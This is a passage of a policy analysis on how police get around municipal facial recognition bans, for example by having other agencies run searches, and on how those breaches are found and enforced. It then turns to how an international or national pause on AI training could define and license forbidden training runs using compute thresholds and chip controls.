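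Mike Sena, the centre's director, told The Markup for *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) that the city's ban does not bind the centre, and that it runs a face search whenever it receives a request to identify someone. "The worst thing I can do is hold onto a potential match," he said. He later told MacMillan that the centre did not want to force anyone to violate a policy, but would not withhold a lead to a murder suspect.

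This is a reasonable position for the centre. Police forces pass each other tips all the time, and a detective who hears a name from a colleague does not usually ask how the colleague got it. An appeal for help is also not necessarily an order for a particular kind of search. When the FBI published pictures of people who had stormed the US Capitol in January 2021, it asked for help in general, and Miami's police chose to assign two detectives to run the pictures through Clearview. If police had to ignore every lead of this kind, they would sometimes have to ignore a correct name in a murder case.

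The reply is that a request is the agency's own act. The detective chooses the picture, the crime and whom to ask, and the neighbouring agency only supplies the software. City staff do not comply with a ban by having someone else do the forbidden thing for them. I also think the city gains nothing from the arrangement, because the risk of a false match is the same and the search leaves fewer records in the city's own files. This reply seems decisive for explicit requests, and the police departments in San Francisco and Austin did not defend theirs.

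It does not settle the case of a lead that really was volunteered. San Francisco's exception for unrequested results was written for such leads. But after the gun case, a department spokesman said the department "would not be able to use any identification obtained via facial recognition software", which is stricter than the ordinance requires.

Bulletins fall between a request for a search and a volunteered lead. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's district attorney at the time of the gun case, told MacMillan that the city's police commonly sent pictures of suspects to other forces in the region, which might run face searches on their own initiative. The San Francisco police could then deny having asked. The department's spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". The public evidence for a deliberate practice is thin and consists mostly of Boudin's account and one known case.

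But the bulletins can have the same effect even when the sender doesn't intend it. If the centre searches every face it is asked to identify, each bulletin it receives leads to a face search. San Francisco's police have had reason to know this since 2020, and they could print "do not run face recognition" on their bulletins. A department that knows what the centre does and leaves out such a line is close to requesting a search.

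Some cities have chosen to let police get information from face recognition through others. The Markup examined 17 bans and found six cities where officials said police could still do this. Pittsburgh's ordinance "shall not affect" technology that another government entity operates. Ricky Burgess, then a council member, voted for it under protest, calling it "window dressing" because, he said, the city was already using face recognition through the state of Pennsylvania. Pittsburgh's police told MacMillan that they do not use face recognition. In Alameda, California, a city official testified that the FBI's software could help in a crime spree, although the city would not be paying for it or "directly seeking" it.

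A detective in Pittsburgh who has the state run a search may therefore be complying with the law, while one in Austin who does the same is breaking it. Counting both as "evasions" would mix violations of a ban with searches that a narrow ban doesn't cover.

### Results from private parties

A shop with face recognition can give police the name of a shoplifter. Rite Aid, Home Depot and Walmart had all used or tested the technology in their stores by 2021, according to The Markup. Police in Madison, Wisconsin, told The Markup that officers could use face recognition results from businesses even though the city bans its own government from using the technology. Police in Easthampton, Massachusetts, accept results from other law enforcement agencies but not from businesses.

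In Northampton, a few miles away, the police chief said that the city's ban allowed the department to use face recognition results from businesses and other agencies. Chad Marlow, a lawyer at the ACLU, said it could use neither, because the city may not spend any resources on face recognition, including staff time. On his reading, an officer who spends ten minutes following up a match from a shop breaks the ban.

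These statements describe what police believe they may do, and The Markup gave no example of a banned force acting on a shop's match. Such cases would be hard to find, because a store guard who phones the police may say only that he recognises a thief from last month, without mentioning that he used software to identify him. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts said it can be difficult for police to track where tips come from and make sure that face recognition played no part. An officer who receives such a tip relies on the technology without knowing it, having neither operated it nor asked anyone else to. If this counted as "use", the ban would be almost impossible to obey.

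A mistake by a shop's system can still lead to an arrest. A New York teenager sued Apple, saying that its security firm had attached his name to footage of someone who had stolen his driving permit. Police arrested him and, according to the suit, soon realised that they had the wrong man. Apple denied using face recognition in its stores.

The surest way to stop a banned agency from getting face recognition results from businesses is to apply the ban to businesses too, as Portland, Oregon, does. The Oregon Bankers Association had asked for an exception so that banks could use the technology to give police evidence in robberies. Airlines, hotels and retailers also wanted exceptions, according to a request from the Portland Business Alliance. The Markup reported that the council granted only one exception, for cases where a business or agency has to use face recognition to comply with another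 law.

San Francisco instead restricts what its police may do with private cameras. Officers may ask the owners for recorded footage of a crime, but department policy bars them from using face recognition "in connection with" such cameras. This clearly covers an officer who runs a face recognition search on a shop's video, but it is less clear whether it covers an owner who runs the search and sends the police a name.

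Private camera networks are also becoming able to do more of a detective's work. eWeek's *Orchestra’s Searchable AI Camera Network Expands in San Francisco Without Clear Oversight* describes how Orchestra, a private company, follows the city's public emergency dispatch data. When a serious incident occurs near one of its cameras, its system can pull the relevant footage and assemble an evidence file. Orchestra says it blurs faces in its video feeds and does not use face recognition. It does not yet work with the police but hopes to sell to them. If it sold to them, they could receive a file about a suspect without requesting that particular search, because the software would start it automatically.

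### A tool that does nearly the same job

In August 2026 San Francisco's police began using BriefCam, a video analysis program developed in Israel. They paid $198,000 for a three-year contract, and their version does not include face recognition, according to Cybernews' *San Francisco wants to police its people with Israeli-made tech*. The program condenses hours of video into minutes and lets an investigator filter it for, say, red cars heading north. It can also follow a person's movements over time, read number plates and alert police when someone they have flagged appears.

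In a September update to the Board of Supervisors, the police presented BriefCam mainly as a way to find vehicles. They wrote that it filters footage by make, model, colour and direction of travel. Without it, they said, investigators would have to review video by hand, which would hinder their work against organised crime and violent crimes involving vehicles.

Critics worry more about people on foot, since the software can also sort them by height, gender and race. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, considers the contract a workaround and accuses the city of "surveillance maximalism". The two accounts are compatible, since police may have bought the program to find getaway cars and could still use it to follow a pedestrian.

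In 2018 BriefCam listed face recognition as one of several search methods in an earlier version of its program, along with similarity of appearance, colour, size, speed, path and the time someone stays in one place. San Francisco's version may differ, but removing face recognition from that list would leave most of the program intact.

BriefCam without face recognition can find more footage of a woman in a red jacket, but it cannot identify a stranger as face recognition can. An investigator could follow her from camera to camera until she gets into a car, then read the plate and look up the owner. This can produce a name without comparing any faces, but only if she drives a car registered to her, and the investigator may lose her if she takes off the jacket. Cybernews writes that the software tracks people with nearly the same accuracy as face recognition, but cites no test.

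San Francisco's ban covers identification by face, so finding someone by her jacket is not a use of face recognition, whoever requests the search. The purchase looks lawful under the ban, but whether it defeats the ban's purpose depends on which concern the ban was meant to address. One concern was false matches. MacMillan reported that by 2024 face recognition had played a role in the wrongful arrests of at least seven Americans, six of them Black. A search by clothing avoids errors in matching faces, although it can confuse two people in similar jackets. Another concern was that police could follow anyone through the city, and BriefCam restores much of that ability.

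A council could close this gap by banning software based on what it does, such as tracking a person across several cameras. But a broad ban of this kind would also cover useful tools, such as a search for a lost child in a yellow coat. San Francisco's separate approval process for surveillance technology is a milder check, but if the police's one-year allowance applies to BriefCam, the Board might not receive a policy until August 2027.

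### When outsiders search the city's data

The reverse also happens, when outside agencies get a city's data through someone who has access to it. San Francisco allows its police to use licence plate readers and has nearly 500 cameras from Flock Safety. California law forbids police to share the data with federal or out-of-state agencies without an order or warrant from a California court.

In May 2026 an audit by San Francisco's police found 299 improper inquiries over about a year. The department's statement, which Techdirt reprinted, said that the regional intelligence centre had searched the city's licence-plate data for federal and out-of-state agencies. The same centre had run face searches for San Francisco's detectives. According to Mission Local (2026), the department then cut off the centre's access and said that federal agencies had sought data from hundreds of other police forces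 as part of the same effort.

The 299 inquiries made up 0.005% of the total, according to the department. That implies about six million inquiries in a year:

299 ÷ 0.00005 ≈ 6 million

This is more than 16,000 a day. Techdirt suspects that the system triggers many of these searches automatically. If so, the improper share would be higher among searches that people chose to run than among all searches.

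A San Francisco Standard investigation found a much larger number. Out-of-state agencies, including police in Georgia and Texas, had accessed the city's plate data 1.6 million times, according to Gazetteer SF's *The SFPD technicality that may bring a Flock to your street*. At least 19 of those searches related to the federal agency Immigration and Customs Enforcement, according to 48 Hills. However, Techdirt attributes a figure of more than 1.6 million to plaintiffs in a lawsuit and applies it to the whole state, so some of these searches may not have covered San Francisco's cameras. Even if they all did, one search of a shared network can cover many cities at once, so an officer in Texas may have had no interest in San Francisco.

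Like the Austin detectives who wrote to Leander, the federal agencies in the audit asked someone with access to run a search and received the result. If those detectives used face recognition, then these agencies used San Francisco's plate readers, even though they never logged in.

California's law avoids this argument because it restricts the agency that holds the data, regardless of who counts as the user. This also makes a breach easier to prove, because the holder usually has a log of each search, while proving that a recipient broke a rule may depend on finding an email or a witness. Cities cannot easily copy this approach for face recognition, because they don't control other cities' police. Austin's council, for example, has no authority over Leander's police. A state legislature could forbid every police force in the state to run face searches for a city that bans them.

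San Francisco has since limited how much data an outsider could reach. Under rules announced in September 2026, Flock's platform will hold the city's plate data for 30 days, whereas police previously had access for 12 months, according to CBS News' *San Francisco tightens rules on automated license plate reader cameras*. Every search must also include a dispatch or incident number. An intermediary with access could still run a search for a federal agency during those 30 days, but would have to enter a number, and an auditor could check whether it was false.

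## How breaches of a use ban come to light and what follows

San Francisco's police described their borrowed searches in a 2023 letter to the Board of Supervisors. City law requires departments to report violations of their surveillance policies, but the letter is weak evidence that self-reporting works, because an outside group already knew about the searches. Secure Justice, the advocacy group suing the police, says it received documents in 2021 that confirmed them, according to 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF’s law that controls police surveillance* (2025). The evidence includes officers' emails, and the suit alleges that the department left several instances out of its annual reports, as KALW (2024) reported.

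The press revealed the searches in Austin. The Washington Post obtained some documents through public records requests and others from anonymous sources. The police department admitted the searches only after the newspaper contacted it, according to Techdirt's *To The Surprise Of Absolutely No One, Cops Under Facial Recognition Bans*. A records request can reveal a breach only if someone thinks to file one and officers have put something in writing.

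Milwaukee's police were not under a ban in February 2026, but they were likewise having outside agencies run searches for them. Jannene reports that the police first disclosed this in April 2025 and that one council member met the chief of staff about it that month. The acting chair of the Fire and Police Commission did not learn of it until a public hearing ten months later, where the police chief and his staff said the department was still sending pictures to outside agencies.

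In each city, roughly two years or more passed between the first known search and the department's admission. San Francisco's first known request dates from May 2020, and the police chief acknowledged violations to a city committee in January 2023, according to the lawsuit. These are only the cases that became public, so the typical delay may be longer.

### Why a borrowed search leaves few traces

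Buying face search software leaves a paper trail, but a police force can ask another agency to run a search with just an email or a phone call. If the software keeps a log, the log belongs to the other agency or its vendor and may name only the officer who ran the search. An audit of every program in Austin's police department would have found no face search software.

Defence lawyers, who often expose police misconduct in criminal trials, rarely get the chance to expose breaches of a face recognition ban. Investigators seldom mention the technology in their reports, even where it is legal. Lawyers and judges told the Post that prosecutors in most places need not tell the defendant about a match, because it is only a lead and not evidence in court. The written account of a case can begin with the detective's next step after the match, such as showing a photograph to a witness.

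Better logs would help most at the agency that runs searches for another. If Leander's police had needed to enter the requesting agency and a case number before each search, a single query would have listed every search they ran for Austin. San Francisco's new rule for licence plate searches similarly requires an incident number. But Austin cannot make Leander keep such a log or hand it over. The state of Texas could require both, and a software vendor could make them a condition of its contract.

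A duty to tell defendants about facial recognition searches would give the information to the people with the strongest reason to use it. The duty would have to cover failed searches, because all five of San Francisco's known searches failed and a rule limited to successful matches would have revealed none of them. It would still miss any search in a case that never reaches court.

### What an audit can find

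San Francisco already audits compliance with its surveillance rules. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (San Francisco Controller's Office, 2025) tested whether a sample of departments had followed the approval and reporting procedures for one technology each. The auditors reported that 31 technologies in use since before the 2019 ordinance still had no approved policy, and 22 of them belonged to the police. This kind of check finds missing paperwork, but it will not uncover conduct such as a detective's email to Daly City.

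The auditors also found that no single body monitors whether departments comply. Departments report complaints against themselves, and if one leaves a complaint out, the Board has no way to know. San Francisco's technology committee had one full-time employee to administer the whole ordinance. San Jose, a larger city nearby, had four full-time employees and a part-timer on its privacy and AI team, which reviewed the access logs of the police's license plate readers. Some of San Francisco's surveillance technologies are exempt from the ordinary process. The Controller's Office counted 26 of these at the district attorney's office and 22 at the sheriff's, and its examples for both include face recognition software.

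Even an auditor who read police emails could easily miss a rare breach. Suppose a department sends 1,000 messages with pictures to outside agencies each year, and five of them ask for a face search. An auditor who reads 50 messages at random has a 95% chance of missing any particular one. The chance of finding at least one of the five is:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

If the auditor did this every year for five years, the chance of finding at least one breach would rise to 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. A single audit that drew 50 messages from the whole five years would have only about a 22% chance of finding one. Searching for every message sent to agencies known to run face searches works better, and is quick for email, but it can't find requests made by phone.

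In July 2026, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 7–4 for a 362-page ordinance that, among many other changes, cut the surveillance technology audit from once a year to once every five years (Mission Local, 2026). Supervisor Jackie Fielder objected that the frequency of the audit was crucial to civil liberties. The ordinance was meant to remove redundant rules from the city code, and a yearly audit that checks only paperwork may well be a poor use of money. It would be better to replace that audit with an annual check of search logs and emails than to do it less often.

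### Orders to stop and lawsuits

The fastest response came in Milwaukee, where the police announced their moratorium the day after the hearing. Pressure from commissioners and council members was enough, without a lawsuit. But the police kept control of the moratorium because they had imposed it themselves.

San Francisco residents have a slower route. Someone who believes a department has violated the surveillance ordinance must first notify the city in writing, and can sue only if the department does not correct the violation within 30 days. The 30-day period makes sense for a camera, which the department can take down, but a face search is over long before anyone sends a notice, and it is unclear what would correct it. If a promise not to do it again is enough, the police can avoid a ruling on any search they have already run. Secure Justice's lawyer argues that such a promise is not "a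 get-out-of-jail-free card", according to Government Technology.

Secure Justice filed its suit in July 2024, seeking a court order against the city's use of face recognition, a review of criminal cases that may have depended on unapproved technology, and an audit of five years of prosecutions. Its director, Brian Hofer, who helped draft the ordinance, told the San Francisco Standard that the police had ignored every notice his group sent, as Biometric Update reported. The suit seems to have produced no ruling or settlement so far. No US court appears to have enforced a face recognition ban against a police force.

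The nearest decided case, *Williams v. San Francisco*, arose under the same ordinance but did not involve face recognition. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, three people who had joined the protests after the police killing of George Floyd sued the city in October 2020. They alleged that police had watched protesters live through a network of 400 cameras for about a week without the Board's approval. In February 2022 the judge ruled for the city, finding that the ordinance's allowance for older equipment covered the cameras because police had used them at the 2019 Pride celebration. The plaintiffs appealed, and the appeal was still pending in December 2022.

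That reasoning would weaken one part of Secure Justice's case, the claim that the police never submitted policies for 42 older technologies. It should not excuse the borrowed searches, because the face recognition ban applies despite the rest of the chapter, including the allowance for old equipment.

Suits like these are expensive and bring residents little money, so the ordinance makes the city pay a winning plaintiff's legal fees. In autumn 2025 Supervisor Matt Dorsey and two colleagues introduced a bill to repeal that provision, according to The Voice of San Francisco. It is unclear whether the bill passed. Dorsey said the provision encourages "baseless but costly lawsuits" that had already wasted hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Electronic Frontier Foundation replied that officials rarely have the resources to police other officials and often do not want to expose their peers, while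 residents cannot sue without a lawyer.

The city's win in the camera case gives Dorsey's complaint some support. But a plaintiff who loses gets no fees, so the provision mainly rewards suits with merit. The city must still pay its own lawyers to defend against the others. EFF also notes that the city paid about $70 million to settle police misconduct suits between 2010 and 2023. This adds little support to its argument, because those settlements were mostly about violence and wrongful arrests.

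European courts have gone further than American ones, with mixed results. Tracol (2025), in *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities*, describes two rulings. In 2020, a British court found that police in South Wales had too much discretion over where to use live face recognition and whom to look for. In 2023, the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the rights of a man whom police identified and arrested in the Moscow metro with the technology's help. Police in both places still use it, which Tracol takes as a sign that courts are weak. The Russian case supports this view better than the British one, because the British judges objected mainly to missing rules, and a police force can comply with such a judgment by writing them.

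### Evidence, discipline and money

A judge could also refuse to admit evidence that came from a forbidden search. American courts do this mainly when police violate the US Constitution. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), one of the cases the Controller's Office cites, the government lost a drug conviction because the FBI had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. Courts usually don't exclude evidence because police broke a city ordinance. California's constitution requires courts to admit relevant evidence unless the federal constitution or a law passed by two-thirds of the state legislature provides otherwise. San Francisco therefore cannot create this remedy on its own.

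Even a state law would be hard to apply, because prosecutors rarely present the match itself, so the judge would have to exclude the evidence that followed from it. In the Austin shop robbery, that could mean the hand tattoo and the social media video, and if the suspect is guilty, he might go free because a detective broke a city resolution. That is a serious consequence for a breach that did not make the other evidence any less reliable. But excluding the evidence would give police a strong reason to obey, since they borrow searches to solve cases.

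Prosecutors can refuse cases that rely on a breach of the ban without needing a court order. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, said he was wary of prosecuting cases that may have relied on information obtained in violation of the ban. But prosecutors can refuse a case for this reason only if they know that a search took place, and the police might not tell them.

Disciplining officers would be simpler, but neither city seems to have done it. San Francisco's police spokesperson confirmed that the department had opened no investigation and disciplined nobody over the searches that other agencies ran for its officers. Austin's police referred vaguely to an investigation and mentioned no punishment.

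Police departments can punish misuse of surveillance when they want to. In April 2026, according to CBS News, San Jose fired an officer who had looked up a domestic violence victim's car in the plate reader system and told the suspect, who was the officer's relative, where it was. That officer acted for a private reason. A detective who gets another agency to run a face search is doing his job by trying to catch a robber, so his managers are much less inclined to punish him. If officers expect no punishment, finding more breaches will not deter them much, except through embarrassment.

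San Francisco's mayor and a state legislator, Matt Haney, now want tougher state penalties for misusing public safety data. These penalties might not apply to borrowed searches. Haney spoke of officers who share sensitive information "without a clear and lawful purpose", and a detective would argue that solving a robbery is a clear and lawful purpose.

A council could also cut the police budget, although no city appears to have done so because its police had another agency run a banned search for them. The police pay almost nothing for these searches, so the council has no contract to cancel, and a general cut would also hurt residents who want more patrols. Threatening to withhold money works better when the police need the council's approval for something else, such as a new camera network.

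Settlements for wrongful arrests give police a reason to check their face recognition matches, but little reason to obey a ban on searching. Detroit, which does not ban its police from using the technology, paid $300,000 to settle with a man whom police had wrongly identified and arrested after a search. The payment compensated him for the error. If an Austin detective has another agency run a search and it finds the right man, the detective has broken the city's rule, but the city has no wrongful arrest to pay for. Settlements can still help persuade officials to adopt a ban. One of Milwaukee's commissioners cited the Detroit payment as a risk to taxpayers.

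### When a ban ends lawfully

Some police forces use face recognition again because their ban has ended. The most recent full count of these bans seems to be from March 2023. According to Governing's *How Should Government Regulate Emerging Technology?*, the digital rights group Fight for the Future listed Vermont and 21 local governments in other states that had at some point banned police use. At least one of those cities had since eased its ban, so at most 21 of the 22 bans were still fully in force. The best available estimate for November 2026 is therefore about 20, and it could be off by several.

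New Orleans let its two-year ban on face recognition expire in 2022 and replaced it with restrictions, after the mayor and the police argued that the technology would help with rising violent crime. California banned police from using it with body cameras for three years from 2020, and the ban lapsed after an attempt to renew it failed by two votes. The bill's co-author, Phil Ting, said three years was the most he could get his colleagues to accept. The expiry date meant that opponents only had to block a new bill, whereas they would have needed a majority to repeal a permanent ban.

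In 2021, Virginia barred local and campus police from using face recognition themselves, after news that Norfolk police had used it without the mayor or most of the council knowing. A year later the state replaced the ban with a law that permits specific uses. Scott Surovell, who sponsored the new law, said legislators had not discussed the earlier limits enough. He also pointed to a loophole that let the state police run searches for local departments.

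San Francisco's voters loosened the rules for police technology in March 2024. The measure allows police to use new tools for one year. That allowance leaves the face recognition ban in place, but the Controller's Office reads another part of the measure as letting police use face recognition on drone video in vehicle pursuits. The mayor had withdrawn an earlier measure with large exceptions after what the ACLU of Northern California called a "wall of opposition".

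Critics see such changes as failures of enforcement. EFF writes that San Francisco's police and supervisors have weakened the 2019 law "bit by bit". On this view, a police force that dislikes a ban can ignore it, wait for crime to rise and then ask politicians to legalize what it was already doing. Virginia's experience partly supports this view, because borrowed searches were already undermining its ban before the legislature replaced it.

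Others see this as democracy working as it should, since a ban that no later majority could repeal would be hard to defend. Lawmakers often pass a ban when they know little about a technology, and some intend to revisit it. One Virginia delegate called his state's ban a "timeout". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that prefers safeguards to bans, says a tool that is unfit for police today may be worth reconsidering later. New Orleans and Virginia replaced their bans in public, through their elected legislatures, and San Francisco's voters decided directly.

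The second view is more convincing for these cases. In none of the sponsors' accounts did a ban end mainly because nobody could enforce it, and in New Orleans crime seems to have been the main reason. The new rules there also made it easier to count searches that other agencies run for the police. City police may now ask a state fusion centre to run a face search, and they must document it. Austin's council, by contrast, had to learn its number of such searches from a newspaper. In New Orleans, Governing reported ten approved requests since 2022, four of which returned possible matches. These are the police's own figures and would not include a search that an officer arranged informally.

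The criticism fits better when a city keeps its ban but makes breaches harder to discover or challenge. San Francisco's switch to audits every five years is an example, and the proposal to end payment of plaintiffs' lawyers would be another. Elected supervisors vote on these changes too, but the public may not notice them because the text of the ban stays the same. Before the vote on the 362-page ordinance, several supervisors complained that they could not make sense of all its changes. One of them, Myrna Melgar, used Anthropic's Claude to understand it and voted against it.

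## What a training pause would forbid and who could permit exceptions

A training pause has to define which training it forbids, clearly enough that developers can tell beforehand whether a planned run is allowed. This is harder than defining a ban on face recognition, where a city can describe the forbidden act in a sentence and a detective knows when he is doing it. Universities, hospitals and hobbyists train AI models all the time, and almost none of those models worry the people who want a pause.

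Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prefer to define forbidden training by what the finished model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that fears human extinction from superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. By the time a test shows that a model is dangerous, the model exists and someone could steal it. Tests also find only the dangers that testers look for, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) points out. Training compute is a less accurate guide to danger, but a developer has to plan it before renting the chips, so a limit on it could apply before training starts.

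### Counting the calculations

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows how the estimate works. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, a design called a mixture of experts. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Six operations per active parameter per token gives:

6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

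Scher and colleagues give about the same figure. If a regulator counted all 671 billion parameters, the total would be about 6 × 10²⁵, or 18 times as much. The House bill's limit is 10²⁵, so DeepSeek-V3 would exceed it only under this second method of counting. A law therefore has to set the method as well as the limit.

Chips calculate faster with 8-bit numbers than with the more precise 16-bit ones, and a developer might argue that 8-bit operations should count for less. The MIRI draft rules this out by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the total operations in the format used, whichever is higher.

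### The limits in the MIRI draft

The draft describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would hold back superintelligence for as long as it takes to make it safe, possibly decades. It sorts training by size:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report and no approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Report beforehand, written approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
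| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |

The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit that between 50 and 100 models had already passed by mid-2025. People could keep running DeepSeek-V3, but nobody could train another model on that scale. The drafters set the limit low because nobody knows how large a model must be to be dangerous, and because they expect better algorithms to produce more capable models from the same amount of compute.

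A separate rule would require any group of connected chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power to be in a facility that its government has declared. Governments would have 120 days to gather these clusters and register their location, type and number, with serial numbers where available. They would then have to update the register at least every 90 days. Private owners could keep their chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

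The limits on chips and on training fit together. With each chip at 40% of its peak speed, the largest unregistered cluster would manage:

16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

10²² ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 160 million seconds, or about five years

Scher and colleagues estimate 7.3 days to reach the reporting line and two years to reach the ban threshold, because they assume 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's speed, and 50% utilization. On either estimate, the owner of 16 unregistered chips could cross the reporting line within weeks without telling anyone. Reaching the ban threshold would take years unless the owner added chips. To finish a 10²⁴ run in 90 days at the slower rate, an evader would need about 320 chips, 20 times the unregistered limit.

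### What a threshold misses

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. The MIRI drafters use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 with less than 10²⁴ FLOP after about 13 months, and a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fall below the ban's threshold in a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

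Regulators can respond by lowering the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel lower it whenever a model reaches a known test score with less compute than its predecessors. In the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body may change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it.

The limit on unregistered chips would also have to fall. If it fell to a third of its previous level each year to keep pace, a limit of 16 chips would become about five after one year and about one after two and a half. Inspectors would then need to monitor single machines in offices and homes. The drafters doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try. This problem is their main reason for also restricting research.

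A threshold can also miss the later stages of training. In pre-training, developers train a model on a huge body of text. In post-training, they improve it further, for example by rewarding it for correct solutions to programming problems. A rule that counted only pre-training would let a company go on improving the models it already has. The MIRI draft therefore caps further training at 10²³ FLOP, but the cap applies to each run. A developer might try ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP on the same model, which together come close to 10²⁴. Inspectors would have to approve each run and could refuse, but it would be simpler for the treaty to cap their combined compute.

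Some improvements need no training. A model often does better if it spends longer working through a problem before answering, which leaves its parameters unchanged. The drafters concede that such methods could weaken an agreement that relies on counting training compute.

### Limits on research, customers' share and chips

Restricting research would slow the algorithmic progress that makes a threshold less effective. The MIRI draft would forbid work that advances general AI, while allowing narrow applications such as self-driving cars. According to the draft, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work, so governments could check compliance through interviews, intelligence and protected whistleblowers. The draft also acknowledges that research bans are normally a bad idea.

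In the United States, such a ban would raise free speech problems. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects AI algorithms but not a model's weights, which make up most of its parameters. Classifying AI research as secret would be a "classic prior restraint", meaning a ban on speech before it occurs, which American courts rarely allow. The Atomic Energy Act is a precedent for doing so, since the government uses it to keep some nuclear research secret. Still, limiting how much computing a company does looks easier to defend in court than limiting what its researchers write.

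A third design restricts how companies use their chips instead of restricting research. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests that companies devote at least 70% of their compute to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research. They would have to publish the code and results of the safety work, with limited exceptions. If a company used its safety share to make its models more capable, its competitors would also benefit, so auditors would not need to judge what counts as safety research. Raising the customers' share to 100% would amount to a pause.

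A ban that covers less than 100% of a large company's chips slows its development of new models without stopping it. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and keeps 5% of them for developing new models. At 40% of their peak speed, those 5,000 chips do 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and reach the House bill's limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 58 days. The company could also buy more chips, which would increase the number in its 5%.

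Customers could help a developer cheat, for instance by using its model to generate training data and selling the data back. AI Futures Project would therefore bar developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data. Auditors with as much access as employees would check that the outside customers were real.

The fourth design restricts what chip factories can make. Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, described what they call a "hardwired pause" in a Mint article summarising a 2026 report they wrote with other researchers. Governments would stop the production of chips that can train models. Factories could still make chips that only run approved models, including chips with a particular model's architecture and weights built into the circuit. Such a chip can answer questions quickly, but it would be impractical to train a new frontier model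 on it. Countries would phase out the older, flexible chips, and might keep a few for declared research in "scientific preserves" under international control.

The proposal relies on the fact that few companies can make advanced chips. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, sells the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and it depends on a single German supplier, Zeiss, for their mirrors. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

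The professors believe that a hardwired pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. That condition carries a lot of weight. They estimate that going well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips. If the compute needed kept falling to a third each year, a run that takes 300,000 chips today would take about five after ten years:

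300,000 ÷ 3¹⁰ ≈ 5

This is probably too gloomy, because progress might slow down a great deal if researchers had few flexible chips to experiment on. The plan would do little at first, because the old chips would keep working for some years. In the meantime, governments would need to limit how people use them and take a fairly complete census of them, as the professors acknowledge. A company whose model is built into millions of chips could also become a privileged monopolist unless governments regulate it.

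### How a licence would work

Few proposals forbid all training, so someone has to decide which runs to allow. Under the MIRI draft, a translation company would need permission to train a model with 2 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, because the run would take 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, just above the reporting threshold.

The company's government applies before training starts by reporting the run to the treaty's technical body, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. The body's staff examine the data under supervision, and a log records what they look at.

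The main condition is that the company may use only techniques on an approved list. The list is meant to keep forbidden research out of permitted training, since an unfamiliar method in the code would suggest that someone had been researching it. The company can agree in advance on small changes it might make during the run, and must report any it makes.

American and Chinese inspectors then visit the data centre, and both must approve the run in writing. They may not remove data or storage devices. During training, the technical body can monitor the run and ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way.

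Either country's inspectors can refuse permission or demand changes, and they can turn a company down solely because they have too little access to the data. If monitoring reveals worrying abilities during an approved run, the technical body can order a pause to that run, or to every run of the same type, until it considers them safe.

The technical body could also grant exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its head considers safe. Some of the training runs allowed under these exceptions could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP. The United States and China could each veto an exception.

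This gives each of the two rivals firm assurance that the other is not training something forbidden, but it puts a heavy burden on everyone else. A Chinese inspector could block a French translation company, and the article on training sets no deadline for a decision. Either rival could delay harmless projects to gain an advantage in another dispute. The company would also have to show its code and data to foreign officials, and a ban on removing disks would not stop an inspector from remembering a clever method.

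A national licence could follow the same steps, with one agency in charge and courts to hear appeals. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that government review of frontier models needs published thresholds, time limits and accountability. Without them, she writes, officials decide at their own discretion, and their decisions can depend on relationships and politics.

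### Reporting duties and the power to stop

As of December 2026, no American statute requires a permit to train an AI model. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) judged in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* that a full tracking and licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation, although existing powers might achieve some of its aims. Bills are pending. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests models, has no regulatory authority.

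| | Duty to report | Power to stop a training run |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law | No general duty; companies may share models voluntarily before release | None in statute |
| California | Yes: safety plans and serious incidents | None |
| New York | Yes, from January 2027 | None |
| European Union | Yes: large models and serious incidents | None aimed at training; the Commission can act against a model on the market |

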